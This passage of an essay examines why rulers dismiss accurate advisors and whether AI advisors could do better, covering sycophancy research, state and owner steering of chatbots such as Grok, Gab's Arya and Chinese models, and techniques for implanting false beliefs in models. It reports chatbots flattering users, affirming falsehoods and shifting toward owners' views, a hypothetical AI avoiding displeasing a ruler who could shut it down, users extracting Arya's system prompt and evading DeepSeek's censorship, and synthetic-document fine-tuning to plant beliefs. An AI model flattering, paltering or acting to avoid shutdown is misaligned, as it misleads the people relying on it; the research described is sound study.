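That September Peng wrote Mao a letter of self-criticism. In his comment on it, Mao (1959) agreed that Peng should study for a few years and said he could visit factories and villages to observe. During the Cultural Revolution, Red Guards beat Peng badly, and he died in custody in 1974.

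### Beijing after Mao

Mao died in September 1976. Some of the party's new leaders, including his successor, Hua Guofeng, held to a principle known as the "two whatevers". It meant upholding whatever Mao had decided and following whatever he had instructed, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2018). On 11 May 1978 a national newspaper, *Guangming Daily*, published a commentary rejecting the principle, titled "Practice is the sole criterion for testing truth".

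"Practice Is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth" argued that people can find out whether a theory is true only by testing it in practice. It gave the example of Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table, which chemists argued about until they discovered elements he had predicted. The article could also cite Mao, who had said much the same in 1937, so it was correcting his followers by the doctrine's own standards.

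According to an article by Hu Deping, several people worked on the commentary, including his father, the senior official Hu Yaobang. Sun Changjiang, its principal author, expected only that some people would be unhappy. Teiwes and Sun (2023) quote him as saying he did not foresee any effect on Hua's position. But Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, supported the commentary and used the debate that followed against Hua. By December Deng was effectively in charge. That month the party also cleared Peng's name.

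The main evidence against the Great Leap was already available in the early 1960s. By 1978, Mao was dead and could no longer punish people for discussing it, and Deng could gain by admitting Mao's mistakes. But Deng limited the discussion. In March 1979 he declared that nobody could question socialism, party rule or Mao's thought, and in 1981 the party concluded that Mao's achievements outweighed his errors. The party had accepted the evidence on farming and industry, where its new leaders wanted to change policy anyway.

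### How a good reasoner can dismiss a good advisor

Hitler reasoned badly when he treated a newspaper's claim that the *Protocols* were a forgery as proof that they were genuine. If the paper would have called them a forgery either way, its claim should not have changed his belief. But a ruler who reasons correctly can still reject an accurate advisor.

Suppose a ruler is 99% sure that his doctrine is true. He thinks there is an 80% chance that his AI advisor is reliable and a 20% chance that an enemy has sabotaged it. A reliable advisor calls the doctrine false 5% of the time if it is true and 95% of the time if it is false. A sabotaged advisor calls it false 90% of the time, whether or not it is true. The ruler asks, and the advisor tells him that the doctrine is false.

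To apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, the ruler multiplies how likely he thought each possibility was before hearing the advisor's answer by how likely that answer would be if the possibility were true.

| Possibility | Probability before the answer | Chance of this answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine true, advisor reliable | 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792 | 0.05 | 0.0396 |
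| Doctrine true, advisor sabotaged | 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198 | 0.90 | 0.1782 |
| Doctrine false, advisor reliable | 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008 | 0.95 | 0.0076 |
| Doctrine false, advisor sabotaged | 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.0018 |

The products add up to 0.2272. The doctrine is true in the first two rows, so his new belief in it is (0.0396 + 0.1782) ÷ 0.2272, or 96%. The advisor is reliable in the first and third rows, so his new trust in it is (0.0396 + 0.0076) ÷ 0.2272, or 21%. He has barely changed his mind about the doctrine, but he now thinks that an enemy has probably sabotaged his advisor. He has not used any motivated reasoning, because sabotage is the best explanation for the answer given what he believed beforehand.

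If a ruler starts out only 60% sure of the doctrine, with the same 80% trust in the advisor, the four products are 0.024, 0.108, 0.304 and 0.072, which add up to 0.508. His belief in the doctrine falls to (0.024 + 0.108) ÷ 0.508, or 26%, while his trust in the advisor falls only to (0.024 + 0.304) ÷ 0.508, or 65%.

If the ruler who was 99% sure of his doctrine had been 99.9% sure that his advisor was reliable, the products would have been about 0.04945, 0.00089, 0.00949 and 0.00001, and his confidence in the doctrine would have fallen to 84%. Complete trust in the advisor would hardly have lowered his confidence further, because he began with odds of 99 to 1 and even a reliable advisor is wrong 5% of the time.

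| Belief in the doctrine before | Trust in the advisor before | Belief after | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 96% | 21% |
| 60% | 80% | 26% | 65% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 84% | 98% |

Making the advisor more accurate does little if the ruler does not trust it. Suppose a reliable advisor made only one mistake in a thousand. The ruler with 80% trust would still be 95% sure of his doctrine after the advisor contradicted it, but with 99.9% trust he would be only 16% sure. Repetition doesn't help much either. If the original advisor examined new evidence and independently reached the same conclusion again, the ruler with 80% trust would still be 95% sure of the doctrine, and his trust in the advisor would fall to about 5%.

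The advisor therefore needs to earn the ruler's trust before he asks about the doctrine. Suppose he first asks it questions whose answers he can check, and expects a reliable advisor to be right 95% of the time but a sabotaged one only half the time. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the advisor is reliable by 1.9, so nine in a row would raise his confidence in it from 80% to more than 99.9%. But a clever enemy would leave the advisor accurate about bridges and the weather and tamper only with its answers about the doctrine. The advisor would then pass every test, and the ruler would learn nothing about whether it had been sabotaged in this way. He would have better evidence if the advisor did something an enemy would not want, such as exposing a real assassin.

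An advisor that affirmed the doctrine would gain trust much more easily. If the first ruler's advisor had called the doctrine true, the ruler's trust in the advisor would have risen from 80% to 97%.

These numbers are invented, and no ruler has such exact opinions. The example also doesn't cover a full fanatic, who is 100% certain of the doctrine. For him the last two rows are zero, so nothing the advisor says can change his mind, and contradicting the doctrine only makes him trust the advisor less.

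### Why officials agree with their superiors

Peng was unusual in contradicting Mao in writing. Fear explains much of the silence around dictators, but even in offices where nobody is in danger, subordinates tell their bosses what the bosses already believe. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), Canice Prendergast explained how sensible employers can cause this.

Suppose a governor sends an inspector to estimate a harvest. Nobody will ever know the exact figure, so the governor cannot pay the inspector for being right. Instead, he pays more if the report comes close to his own rough estimate. This gives the inspector a reason to visit the fields, because a careful report will usually come closer than a guess. But if the inspector estimates 60 tonnes from the fields and hears that the governor expects 100, he can earn more by reporting 85, a figure that partly reflects the governor's own opinion.

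Prendergast concluded that employers may do better to give up this kind of performance pay, even though people then work less hard. But Christian Ewerhart and Patrick Schmitz show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can make a worker both put in the effort and report truthfully. That could help a company, but a contract needs someone to enforce it, and no court would have forced Stalin to reward Kraval' for reporting a population of 162 million.

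Dictators can also end up with bad advice because competent advisors are more dangerous to them. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2011) models this problem. Suppose half of all plots against a ruler would succeed with the help of his vizier, or chief minister, and the other half would fail and get the vizier killed. A competent vizier can tell which plots would succeed and joins those, while an incompetent one can't tell and so refuses to join any. The dictator may therefore be safer with the incompetent one, especially if his hold on power is weak. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called this a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts.

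Other models describe further threats to a dictator from his subordinates. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016), Alexei Zakharov studied how a subordinate's loyalty depends on his other options. A talented minister might also be useful to the next ruler, so he has less reason to protect this one. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues have been developing a model in which the subordinate can try to take the dictator's place.

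### An advisor with no career to lose

An AI advisor has no family or pension to lose, so it would not have needed Peng's courage to report the famine. If it also has no ambitions, plotters have nothing to offer it, and a dictator could have an advisor that is both loyal and highly competent. This is the best reason to think that AI could succeed where ministers failed. Even rulers who choose mediocre people might want a brilliant advisor if they didn't have to fear it.

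A dictator would still have to trust the people who maintain the AI. A plotter who could not bribe the AI might bribe an engineer to change it, so a dictator who used to appoint loyal but mediocre ministers might start appointing loyal but mediocre engineers. He could also fear that a very capable AI would develop aims of its own. If it did, and could pursue them only while running, it would have a reason to avoid annoying him, since he could shut it down.

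Prendergast's problem doesn't depend on fear, so it could remain with AI advisors. Raters who reward a model for agreeing with them are like the governor who pays his inspector for matching his estimate, so a model can become sycophantic without having a career at stake. Developers can reduce this problem where they can check the answers, as in mathematics, but it is harder to avoid on questions about secret plots.

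An advisor that only wants to be useful may also slant its advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an advisor who largely shares his superior's goals but cares less than she does about the option of rejecting every proposal. Because he fears she will reject them all, he recommends projects that look good to her at first sight, even when both would be better off with another one. An AI that wanted to stop a ruler's mass arrests might similarly recommend show trials for the supposed ringleaders because it expected him to reject an amnesty. An AI that set out the evidence without seeking a particular decision would not have this motive. In the experiment *Just the facts*, people given plain evidence still changed their minds.

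The ruler can also replace an AI more easily than he can replace a minister. After Stalin killed his statisticians, he had to find new ones competent enough to run a census. With AIs, the ruler can switch off each one that disagrees and try another until one affirms his doctrine, even though none of them was ever afraid.

People also collect much of the information that an AI uses. If village officials invent harvest figures because they fear their county superiors, an honest AI may repeat the figures without knowing they are false. It could check them against satellite pictures or grain shipments, and would probably notice absurd ones, but it would have more trouble detecting evidence forged by the police.

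### Danish councillors and Brazilian mayors

Researchers have tested elected politicians, though no one has run an experiment on dictators. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), Martin Baekgaard, Julian Christensen and colleagues invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. Some saw a table of parents' opinions about two schools. At the first, 107 parents were satisfied and 32 were not, while at the second, 47 were satisfied and 9 were not. The second school had done better, with 84% satisfied compared with 77%, but the councillors had to work out the percentages to see this.

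When the researchers called the schools A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors chose correctly, and their political views made no difference. The researchers told other councillors that one school was public and the other private, which is a long-running dispute in Danish politics. They also ran the test with a choice between road maintenance companies. Across these tests, 84–98% of the councillors whose views most favoured the right answer got it right, but only 38–61% of those whose views most opposed it did. Ordinary Danes showed a similar bias.

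In another experiment, giving the councillors more evidence did not narrow the gap between the two political extremes. They compared public and private rehabilitation centres after seeing one, three or five rows of figures, all of which favoured the same centre. When the private centre was better, the gap grew from 28 points with one row to 50 points with five, mainly because councillors who welcomed the result became better at recognising it, while those who disliked it hardly changed. When the public centre was better, the growth in the gap was not statistically significant, so the experiment is stronger evidence that extra data failed to help than that it did harm.

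Baekgaard and colleagues think the councillors were more likely engaging in motivated reasoning than combining the table with what they already knew about public and private services, as the ruler does in the Bayesian example. Their reasons are that they had told the councillors to judge only by the figures shown, and that ordinary updating would not make prior views matter more as the evidence grew. That seems right for these tests. But the figures were openly fictitious and nobody lost anything by answering wrongly, so some councillors may have been expressing an opinion about private schools instead of trying to calculate the answer.

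Making politicians explain themselves does not seem to reduce their bias. When Danish councillors had to write an argument for someone who disagreed with them, they spent more time on the evidence but became more biased. The increase came from experienced councillors, while newly elected ones showed no such change. A ruler who has defended a doctrine in public for thirty years has had even more practice at arguing for his views, so having to explain himself might also make him more biased.

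Brazilian local officials were more receptive. *How Research Affects Policy* (Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues, 2021) first asked 764 of them, nearly half of them mayors, to estimate how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. The officials could then buy the results of a study with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most moved their estimates towards the study's result, and moved further when the study was larger, but about a quarter did not change their estimates at all. The paper found no evidence that, on average, officials twisted the findings to fit what they had believed, though the data were too limited to rule this out.

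In a second experiment, the researchers invited a random group from 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes, which studies had found to be effective. About 38% of those invited came, and some acted on what they heard. After 15 to 24 months, attending had raised the chance that a town used the letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%.

The Danish and Brazilian results are consistent if politicians welcome evidence on questions where they have not taken sides. Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money, and don't contradict anything a mayor has promised. The advice also came through an association of municipalities that the mayors already trusted. A fanatical ruler might likewise take his AI's advice on how to collect taxes. But that would not necessarily make him more willing to hear that the minority is innocent, because he has already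 taken a side on that question, much like a Danish councillor reading about private schools.

### What it costs to admit a mistake

Suppose the advisor convinces the ruler that the plot for which he executed thousands of people never existed. If he tells the country, he gives the victims' families a reason to want him dead, and he may lose the support of the officers who carried out the executions, because they could expect to stand trial. A party that claims the right to rule because it alone understands history also puts that claim at risk when it admits a disastrous error. So the ruler may believe his advisor and still order it never to repeat what it said.

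Each killing makes a ruler less likely to listen to an honest advisor. In a later model of disastrous decisions by autocrats, Egorov and Sonin found that repression makes a ruler less likely to lose power but gives him more to lose if he does. He therefore cares more about loyalty and less about competence, and his decisions get worse. Egorov and Sonin cite Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivisation as cases where better-informed subordinates had no chance to prevent a catastrophe. If they are right, an honest advisor has its best chance before the first executions, when the ruler has less to lose by changing his mind.

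Mao knew that a leader could be denounced after his death, as Khrushchev had denounced Stalin's crimes to a party congress in 1956, three years after Stalin died. In the summer of 1962, China's head of state, Liu Shaoqi, reportedly told Mao that history would judge them both for the famine and that even the cannibalism would go into the books. Mao asked what would become of his policies after his death. He launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, and Liu died in custody in 1969.

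A ruler can sometimes retreat from a harmful policy without admitting responsibility for it. In March 1930, when forced collectivisation had brought the Soviet countryside close to revolt, Stalin published an article blaming local officials for being "dizzy with success", and for a time he let peasants leave the collective farms. In November 1938 he halted the mass arrests of the Great Purge and blamed the secret police. He later had their chief, Nikolai Yezhov, shot. Both retreats saved lives. An advisor that wanted to save lives might suggest a similar retreat, but a truthful advisor could not write an article like Stalin's, because the advisor would have to say that Stalin had given the orders.

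A retreat like this also leaves the false belief in place. Stalin blamed Yezhov but still believed that enemies were everywhere. In January 1953 *Pravda* announced that a group of doctors, most of them Jewish, had been murdering Soviet leaders. Stalin died on 5 March. On 4 April his successors announced that the police had obtained the doctors' confessions illegally, and released the survivors.

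## Do governments, owners and users ask for AI that agrees with them?

A ruler who wanted an AI to confirm his doctrine would be asking for something other people already want. Ordinary users often prefer chatbots that take their side, and developers have trained chatbots to do so, mostly unintentionally. Governments and owners have also deliberately changed chatbots because they disliked the answers.

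### How chatbots learn to agree

To fine-tune a chatbot on human ratings, a developer shows people pairs of answers and asks which they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. The chatbot therefore picks up the raters' preference for agreement.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) studied ratings that Anthropic had collected to make its chatbots more helpful. They described the answers by 23 features, including whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model used these features to predict which answer people preferred and was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a very large model trained on the same ratings. Other things being equal, people preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs.

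In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users found that the new version praised almost anything they proposed. The company withdrew the update within days. It later blamed several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Two studies from November 2026 suggest that ratings are only part of the cause of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found only a modest preference for answers that validate the user in three collections of ratings, and it was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences*, by Yang, Zehr and colleagues, tested three small open models at each stage of training. Before any fine-tuning, the models sided with a user's stated opinion about 72% of the time when choosing between two options. After fine-tuning on example answers, they did so 80–92% of the time. The next stage,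 training on people's preferences, increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons.

Large commercial models may differ from these small ones. Developers also often use bigger chatbots to write the example answers, so ratings could still have had an indirect effect. But a ruler's engineers could probably leave out the ratings and still get an advisor that tended to agree with him.

### People like agreement, up to a point

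People prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to one that criticizes them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

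In the most realistic of the study's three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side felt about 25% more in the right than those whose chatbot disapproved, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants often called the flattering chatbots "objective" or "honest". A ruler may likewise mistake a flattering advisor for an honest one.

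In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje, Meryl Ye and colleagues ran three experiments in which 3,285 people talked with chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. They told some of the chatbots to validate the person's view and others to challenge it. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that, compared with a control group, people who talked to the agreeable chatbot became 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while people who talked to the challenging chatbot became 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

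These are small changes after one short conversation. A bigger worry for honest advisors is that participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Their chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the option a person already leaned towards than against it. It still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because it also mentioned things they had not considered. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

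When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, this moderating effect shrank, and participants found the chatbot less useful and enjoyable. People could like agreement and still dislike grovelling, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the other two studies, which compared a chatbot that agreed with one that disapproved or argued.

A mildly sycophantic advisor could therefore help a ruler somewhat, as long as it mentioned the facts that contradicted him. But he could order one that flatters him far more than the average customer wants.

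### Four ways to distort an answer

An AI can mislead a ruler without flattering him, and some distortions would do more than others to strengthen his beliefs. The table shows what could happen if he asked whether the minority was plotting when in fact it was not.

| Distortion | What the ruler gets |
|---|---|
| Censorship | Somebody removes the answer, or the documents it relies on, before he sees it |
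| Refusal | The advisor declines to discuss the minority |
| Slanted framing | The advisor lists three members who bought fertiliser and omits the thousands who did nothing suspicious |
| Active affirmation of falsehood | The advisor tells him that the plot exists |

Censorship and refusal deprive the ruler of a correction but give him no new reason to believe in the plot, and he may notice that something is missing. Slanted framing is harder to notice. Rathje and colleagues traced the increase in extremity mainly to one-sided facts, and found that validation mostly made the conversation more enjoyable. A doctrine-affirming AI could therefore rely largely on paltering (misleading with true statements), though it would have to say something false if the ruler asked directly whether the plot existed.

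### China's rules

China has required chatbots to follow an official line since August 2023, when its interim rules on generative AI took effect. The rules require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid both "false and harmful" information and content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. But they cover only services for the public in mainland China, so officials could use their own AI to discuss what the public may not read.

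In February 2024 a national standards committee turned these principles into tests in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. It also needs two more sets of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from one set and no more than 5% of a sample from the other.

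A model should answer some questions about China's political system, history and revolutionary heroes, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. The chatbot has to discuss some political subjects in a way that the authorities will accept, which encourages slanted framing.

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard based on this document, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, the standard has the same minimum of 2,000 questions and the same number of risks, and is recommended rather than mandatory. A company that wants official approval for a public chatbot still has good reason to follow it. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time, but only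 in general terms.

In a study published in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models the same 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36% of the time and Baidu's 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused less than 3% of the time. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and contain more errors. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Its developers may not have intended this, since a model trained on no text about Liu might guess.

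The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and reported that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. This is consistent with Pan and Xu's results, which are better evidence because the centre belongs to a rival government and chose which narratives to test.

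All four kinds of distortion occur in Chinese chatbots. Users of DeepSeek's app have seen it start to answer a question about a forbidden subject and then delete the answer, which is censorship by a filter outside the model. More often, the model itself refuses to answer or gives the party's side of a dispute. It has also told users that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. This is false, because no mainland government ruled the island until the Qing dynasty annexed it in 1684.

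### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023, complaining that other developers were training their models to be politically correct. He promised an AI that would seek the truth as far as possible. By December, some users were complaining that xAI's chatbot, Grok, gave left-leaning answers, and Musk said the company would move it closer to neutral.

In February 2025 users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction. In May Grok began replying to questions about baseball and other unrelated topics by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often raised. The company said somebody had changed the system prompt without authorisation, and it began publishing its prompts.

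The next dispute began in June, when a user asked Grok a factual question, whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly. Musk called this "objectively false" and said he was working on it, although most counts of politically motivated killings in that period supported Grok's answer. A few days later he said he planned to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain it on the result.

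In early July xAI added instructions telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white hatred. The company deleted posts and removed the instruction about political incorrectness.

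On 12 July xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update that had been live for sixteen hours. The update included instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. xAI said this had led Grok to echo users' extremist views, and Musk said it had been "too eager to please". By this account, the company wanted a blunter and more engaging chatbot, nobody asked for praise of Hitler, and Grok picked up the Nazism from some of its users.

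Grok 4, which xAI released that same week, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it searched for xAI's or Musk's views to match them. If so, an AI can shift its answers towards its owner's views without an order to do so, much as Prendergast's inspector shifts his report towards the governor's guess. xAI told the model to rely on its own analysis instead.

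Deliberate changes also affected Grok's answers. On 10 July Musk apologised for an "idiotic" answer in which Grok had named misinformation as a major threat to Western civilisation. The next day Grok named low birth rates, a frequent concern of Musk's. The *New York Times* put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and reported in September that by 11 July its answers to more than half had moved to the right. Some answers, mostly on social issues, moved to the left, so Musk's control was far from complete.

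In November 2025 Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. It later withdrew the claim, and French prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation. In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League ranked Grok last of six models at recognising and countering antisemitic and extremist material. Grok scored 21 out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude scored 80. The problem therefore persisted after the July repair, though neither the post nor the ranking shows that Musk wanted such answers.

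The search for Musk's views and the changed answer about civilisation were examples of slanted framing. The instruction to ignore unwelcome sources was closer to censorship, because it removed evidence before Grok could use it. In the posts about Jews and Auschwitz, Grok affirmed falsehoods.

### Chatbots for an ideological market

Gab, an American social network popular with the far right, set out to offer AI that promotes an ideology. In January 2024 it launched a collection of chatbots with different characters, including one of Hitler. Reporters found that several denied the Holocaust or questioned its scale.

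That April, users persuaded Gab's main chatbot, Arya, to print its system prompt. In it, Gab told Arya to believe that the Holocaust narrative was exaggerated, that climate change was a scam and that the 2020 American election was rigged. Gab also told Arya to be unbiased. Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, has presented his AI as an answer to liberal bias at large technology companies.

Gab's Arya is the clearest case of a sponsor asking an AI to actively affirm falsehoods. Gab needed only a few sentences of instructions to do this, and did not have to train a model from scratch or employ many engineers. How deeply training could implant such beliefs is a separate question, but the fact that Arya readily revealed its instructions suggests that Gab had not implanted the beliefs very deeply.

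Arya's customers also chose it knowingly. Someone who goes to Gab for a chatbot has probably already rejected the mainstream ones, so he may never use an honest competitor, though he can still easily open another chatbot.

### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok's posts about Hitler, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. To be truth-seeking, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Neutrality means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

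The order responds to some real errors. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders when users asked for pictures of them. In February 2024, Google temporarily stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after similar complaints, and admitted that some of the pictures were historically inaccurate.

Critics, including civil-liberties groups and the Democratic senator Ed Markey, argue that the order lets the government decide what counts as true. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma, and lists systemic racism and unconscious bias among the concepts it objects to. Researchers study both, and whether either exists in a particular place is partly a factual question. A company that fears losing federal contracts might tell its model to avoid such subjects, and might then sell the same model to everyone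 else.

Supporters reply that any customer may specify what it wants to buy, and that the order does not regulate models sold to the public. Its ban on partisan judgments covers the right as well as the left. Vendors can also comply by disclosing their system prompts or other documents. In its December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office mainly asked for such documentation and a way to report bad answers. It did not list approved opinions.

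The guidance makes the critics' worst fear less likely, but officials will still have to judge complaints, and they may be quicker to see bias against their own side. In September 2025 the government agreed to let agencies use Grok for 42 cents per agency, which some advocacy groups found hard to reconcile with a demand for neutrality. The order's text does not call for any of the four distortions. If officials enforced it one-sidedly, the most likely results would be refusals and slanted framing on questions about race and sex.

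### Everyone's AI is truthful

Musk describes Grok as truth-seeking, Gab told Arya it was unbiased, and the American order puts truth-seeking first. The Chinese rules forbid false information. The Soviet party newspaper that condemned the 1937 census was called *Pravda*, which means "truth". Nearly every sponsor of an AI claims to be on the side of truth, and many believe it, so the claim doesn't help a buyer choose between AIs.

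Companies that stay out of politics have interests too. The essay *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI developers will have an incentive to train away any concerns their models raise about AI development. A company that did this could also describe the change as correcting an error, and it might be right.

We learn more from what a sponsor does when its AI contradicts it on a question that outsiders can check. Musk responded to Grok's answer about political violence by promising to change Grok, without first showing that the answer was wrong. If a developer publishes its AI's instructions, outsiders can see when those instructions change, as users did with Grok in July 2025, but they can't see what the company has changed by retraining.

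None of these sponsors is a fanatical regime like Hitler's or Stalin's. The United States has an elected government, and xAI and Gab are private companies that don't govern anyone. Gab's instructions come closest to a fanatical doctrine, since they include a claim that Nazis still use to defend Hitler.

China is harder to classify. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* distinguishes authoritarian governments, which concentrate power but tolerate some private life, from totalitarian ones, which also demand complete ideological control. Mao's China was totalitarian. Most scholars call today's government authoritarian, though some think it has moved back towards totalitarianism under Xi Jinping. It has also detained Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the north-west, on an enormous scale. Its chatbot rules mainly protect the party from criticism, which a government can want even if it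 isn't certain of its doctrine.

A fanatical government could give its chatbots instructions like Gab's and require them to pass tests like China's. It could also block every foreign chatbot, so that its people could use only the ones it controls.

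## Can a capable AI be made to believe a false doctrine?

Gab needed only a few sentences of instructions to make its chatbot deny the Holocaust, but the model had still been trained on a great deal of true history. An advisor that only recites a doctrine can reveal the truth when someone phrases a question cleverly, and it may ignore the doctrine altogether when it plans a budget. To prevent this, a fanatical government would have to change what the model treats as true even when nobody mentions the doctrine.

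### Four ways to put a falsehood into a model

Suppose officials want their AI to believe that a minority is sabotaging the harvest. The easiest way is to say so in the system prompt, which is text the model reads before it answers. The model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training, and a system prompt doesn't change them. If an official deletes the sentence about sabotage, the model returns to its old answers.

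Officials could instead fine-tune the model on approved answers. They would write several thousand questions about farming and the minority, with answers that blame saboteurs, and training would make the model more likely to give such answers. Its knowledge of rainfall and crop disease could survive, because it can produce the approved answers just by learning what to say when the minority comes up. The effect does spread somewhat beyond the training topics. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less on questions further from those topics, but still behaved differently on a task that tests for gender bias.

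A third method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic described in April 2025. Officials would begin with a detailed description of a world in which the sabotage is real. A language model would turn this into tens of thousands of documents, such as news reports, textbook pages and letters between farm managers. Many would mention the sabotage only in passing. The officials would then train their AI to predict these texts, as its developers had trained it on ordinary text. The documents contain no instructions for answering users, but an AI that expects sabotage will predict a farm inspector's report better, so the training pushes it to expect sabotage. Wang and colleagues found that they could insert all but the most implausible beliefs this way.

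The government could also remove whatever contradicts the doctrine from the original training data. This is the most expensive method, because the developer has to train a new model from scratch. It also leaves the model ignorant of the contrary evidence, which is different from believing the doctrine. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models on text from which they had removed material about biological weapons. The knowledge was hard to train back in later, but the models could still use it when somebody supplied it in the conversation. Filtering for a doctrine would be harder, because the evidence against it is so widespread. To hide that drought ruins crops, for example, officials would have to remove much of agronomy.

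### Saying the doctrine and reasoning with it

A model that only repeats the doctrine will blame saboteurs when the government asks who is ruining the harvest, but it will recommend irrigation and fertiliser when a farm manager asks how to grow more wheat. A model that reasons from the doctrine will instead recommend that the farm manager post guards against saboteurs.

Many censored models seem to repeat the doctrine without believing it. In January 2025, users got around the censorship in DeepSeek's chatbot by asking it to swap some letters for numbers, and it described the man who blocked a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. The model still had the knowledge, and the censorship worked only on certain wordings.

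The line between what a language model says and what it believes can be blurry. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have something more like a collection of belief-like habits than crisp, easily checked beliefs. A model could blame saboteurs in an essay, order fertiliser when it manages a farm, and hesitate when asked to explain the difference. Researchers therefore test many habits and see how well they agree.

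### Baking cakes at 450°F

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran the most thorough tests of this kind. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, believe 24 false claims, one at a time. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers compared three methods: a persuasive system prompt, direct edits to the weights linking two concepts, and training on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

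The researchers tested whether the model used a claim in its reasoning by giving it tasks that depended on the claim but didn't mention it, such as programming a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintenance, which depends on how hot their ovens run. To test how firmly it held the claim, they told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and they had another AI argue with it for four turns. They also examined the model's internal activity with probes, simple programs that learn to tell from this activity whether a model is processing a true or a false statement.

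The system prompt got the model to use the false claims in its work, but the model often gave them up under pressure. Editing the weights directly worked badly on almost every test. After training on synthetic documents, the model used most of the false claims, defended them and sometimes tried to persuade the AI that was arguing with it. Ordinary probes mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false.

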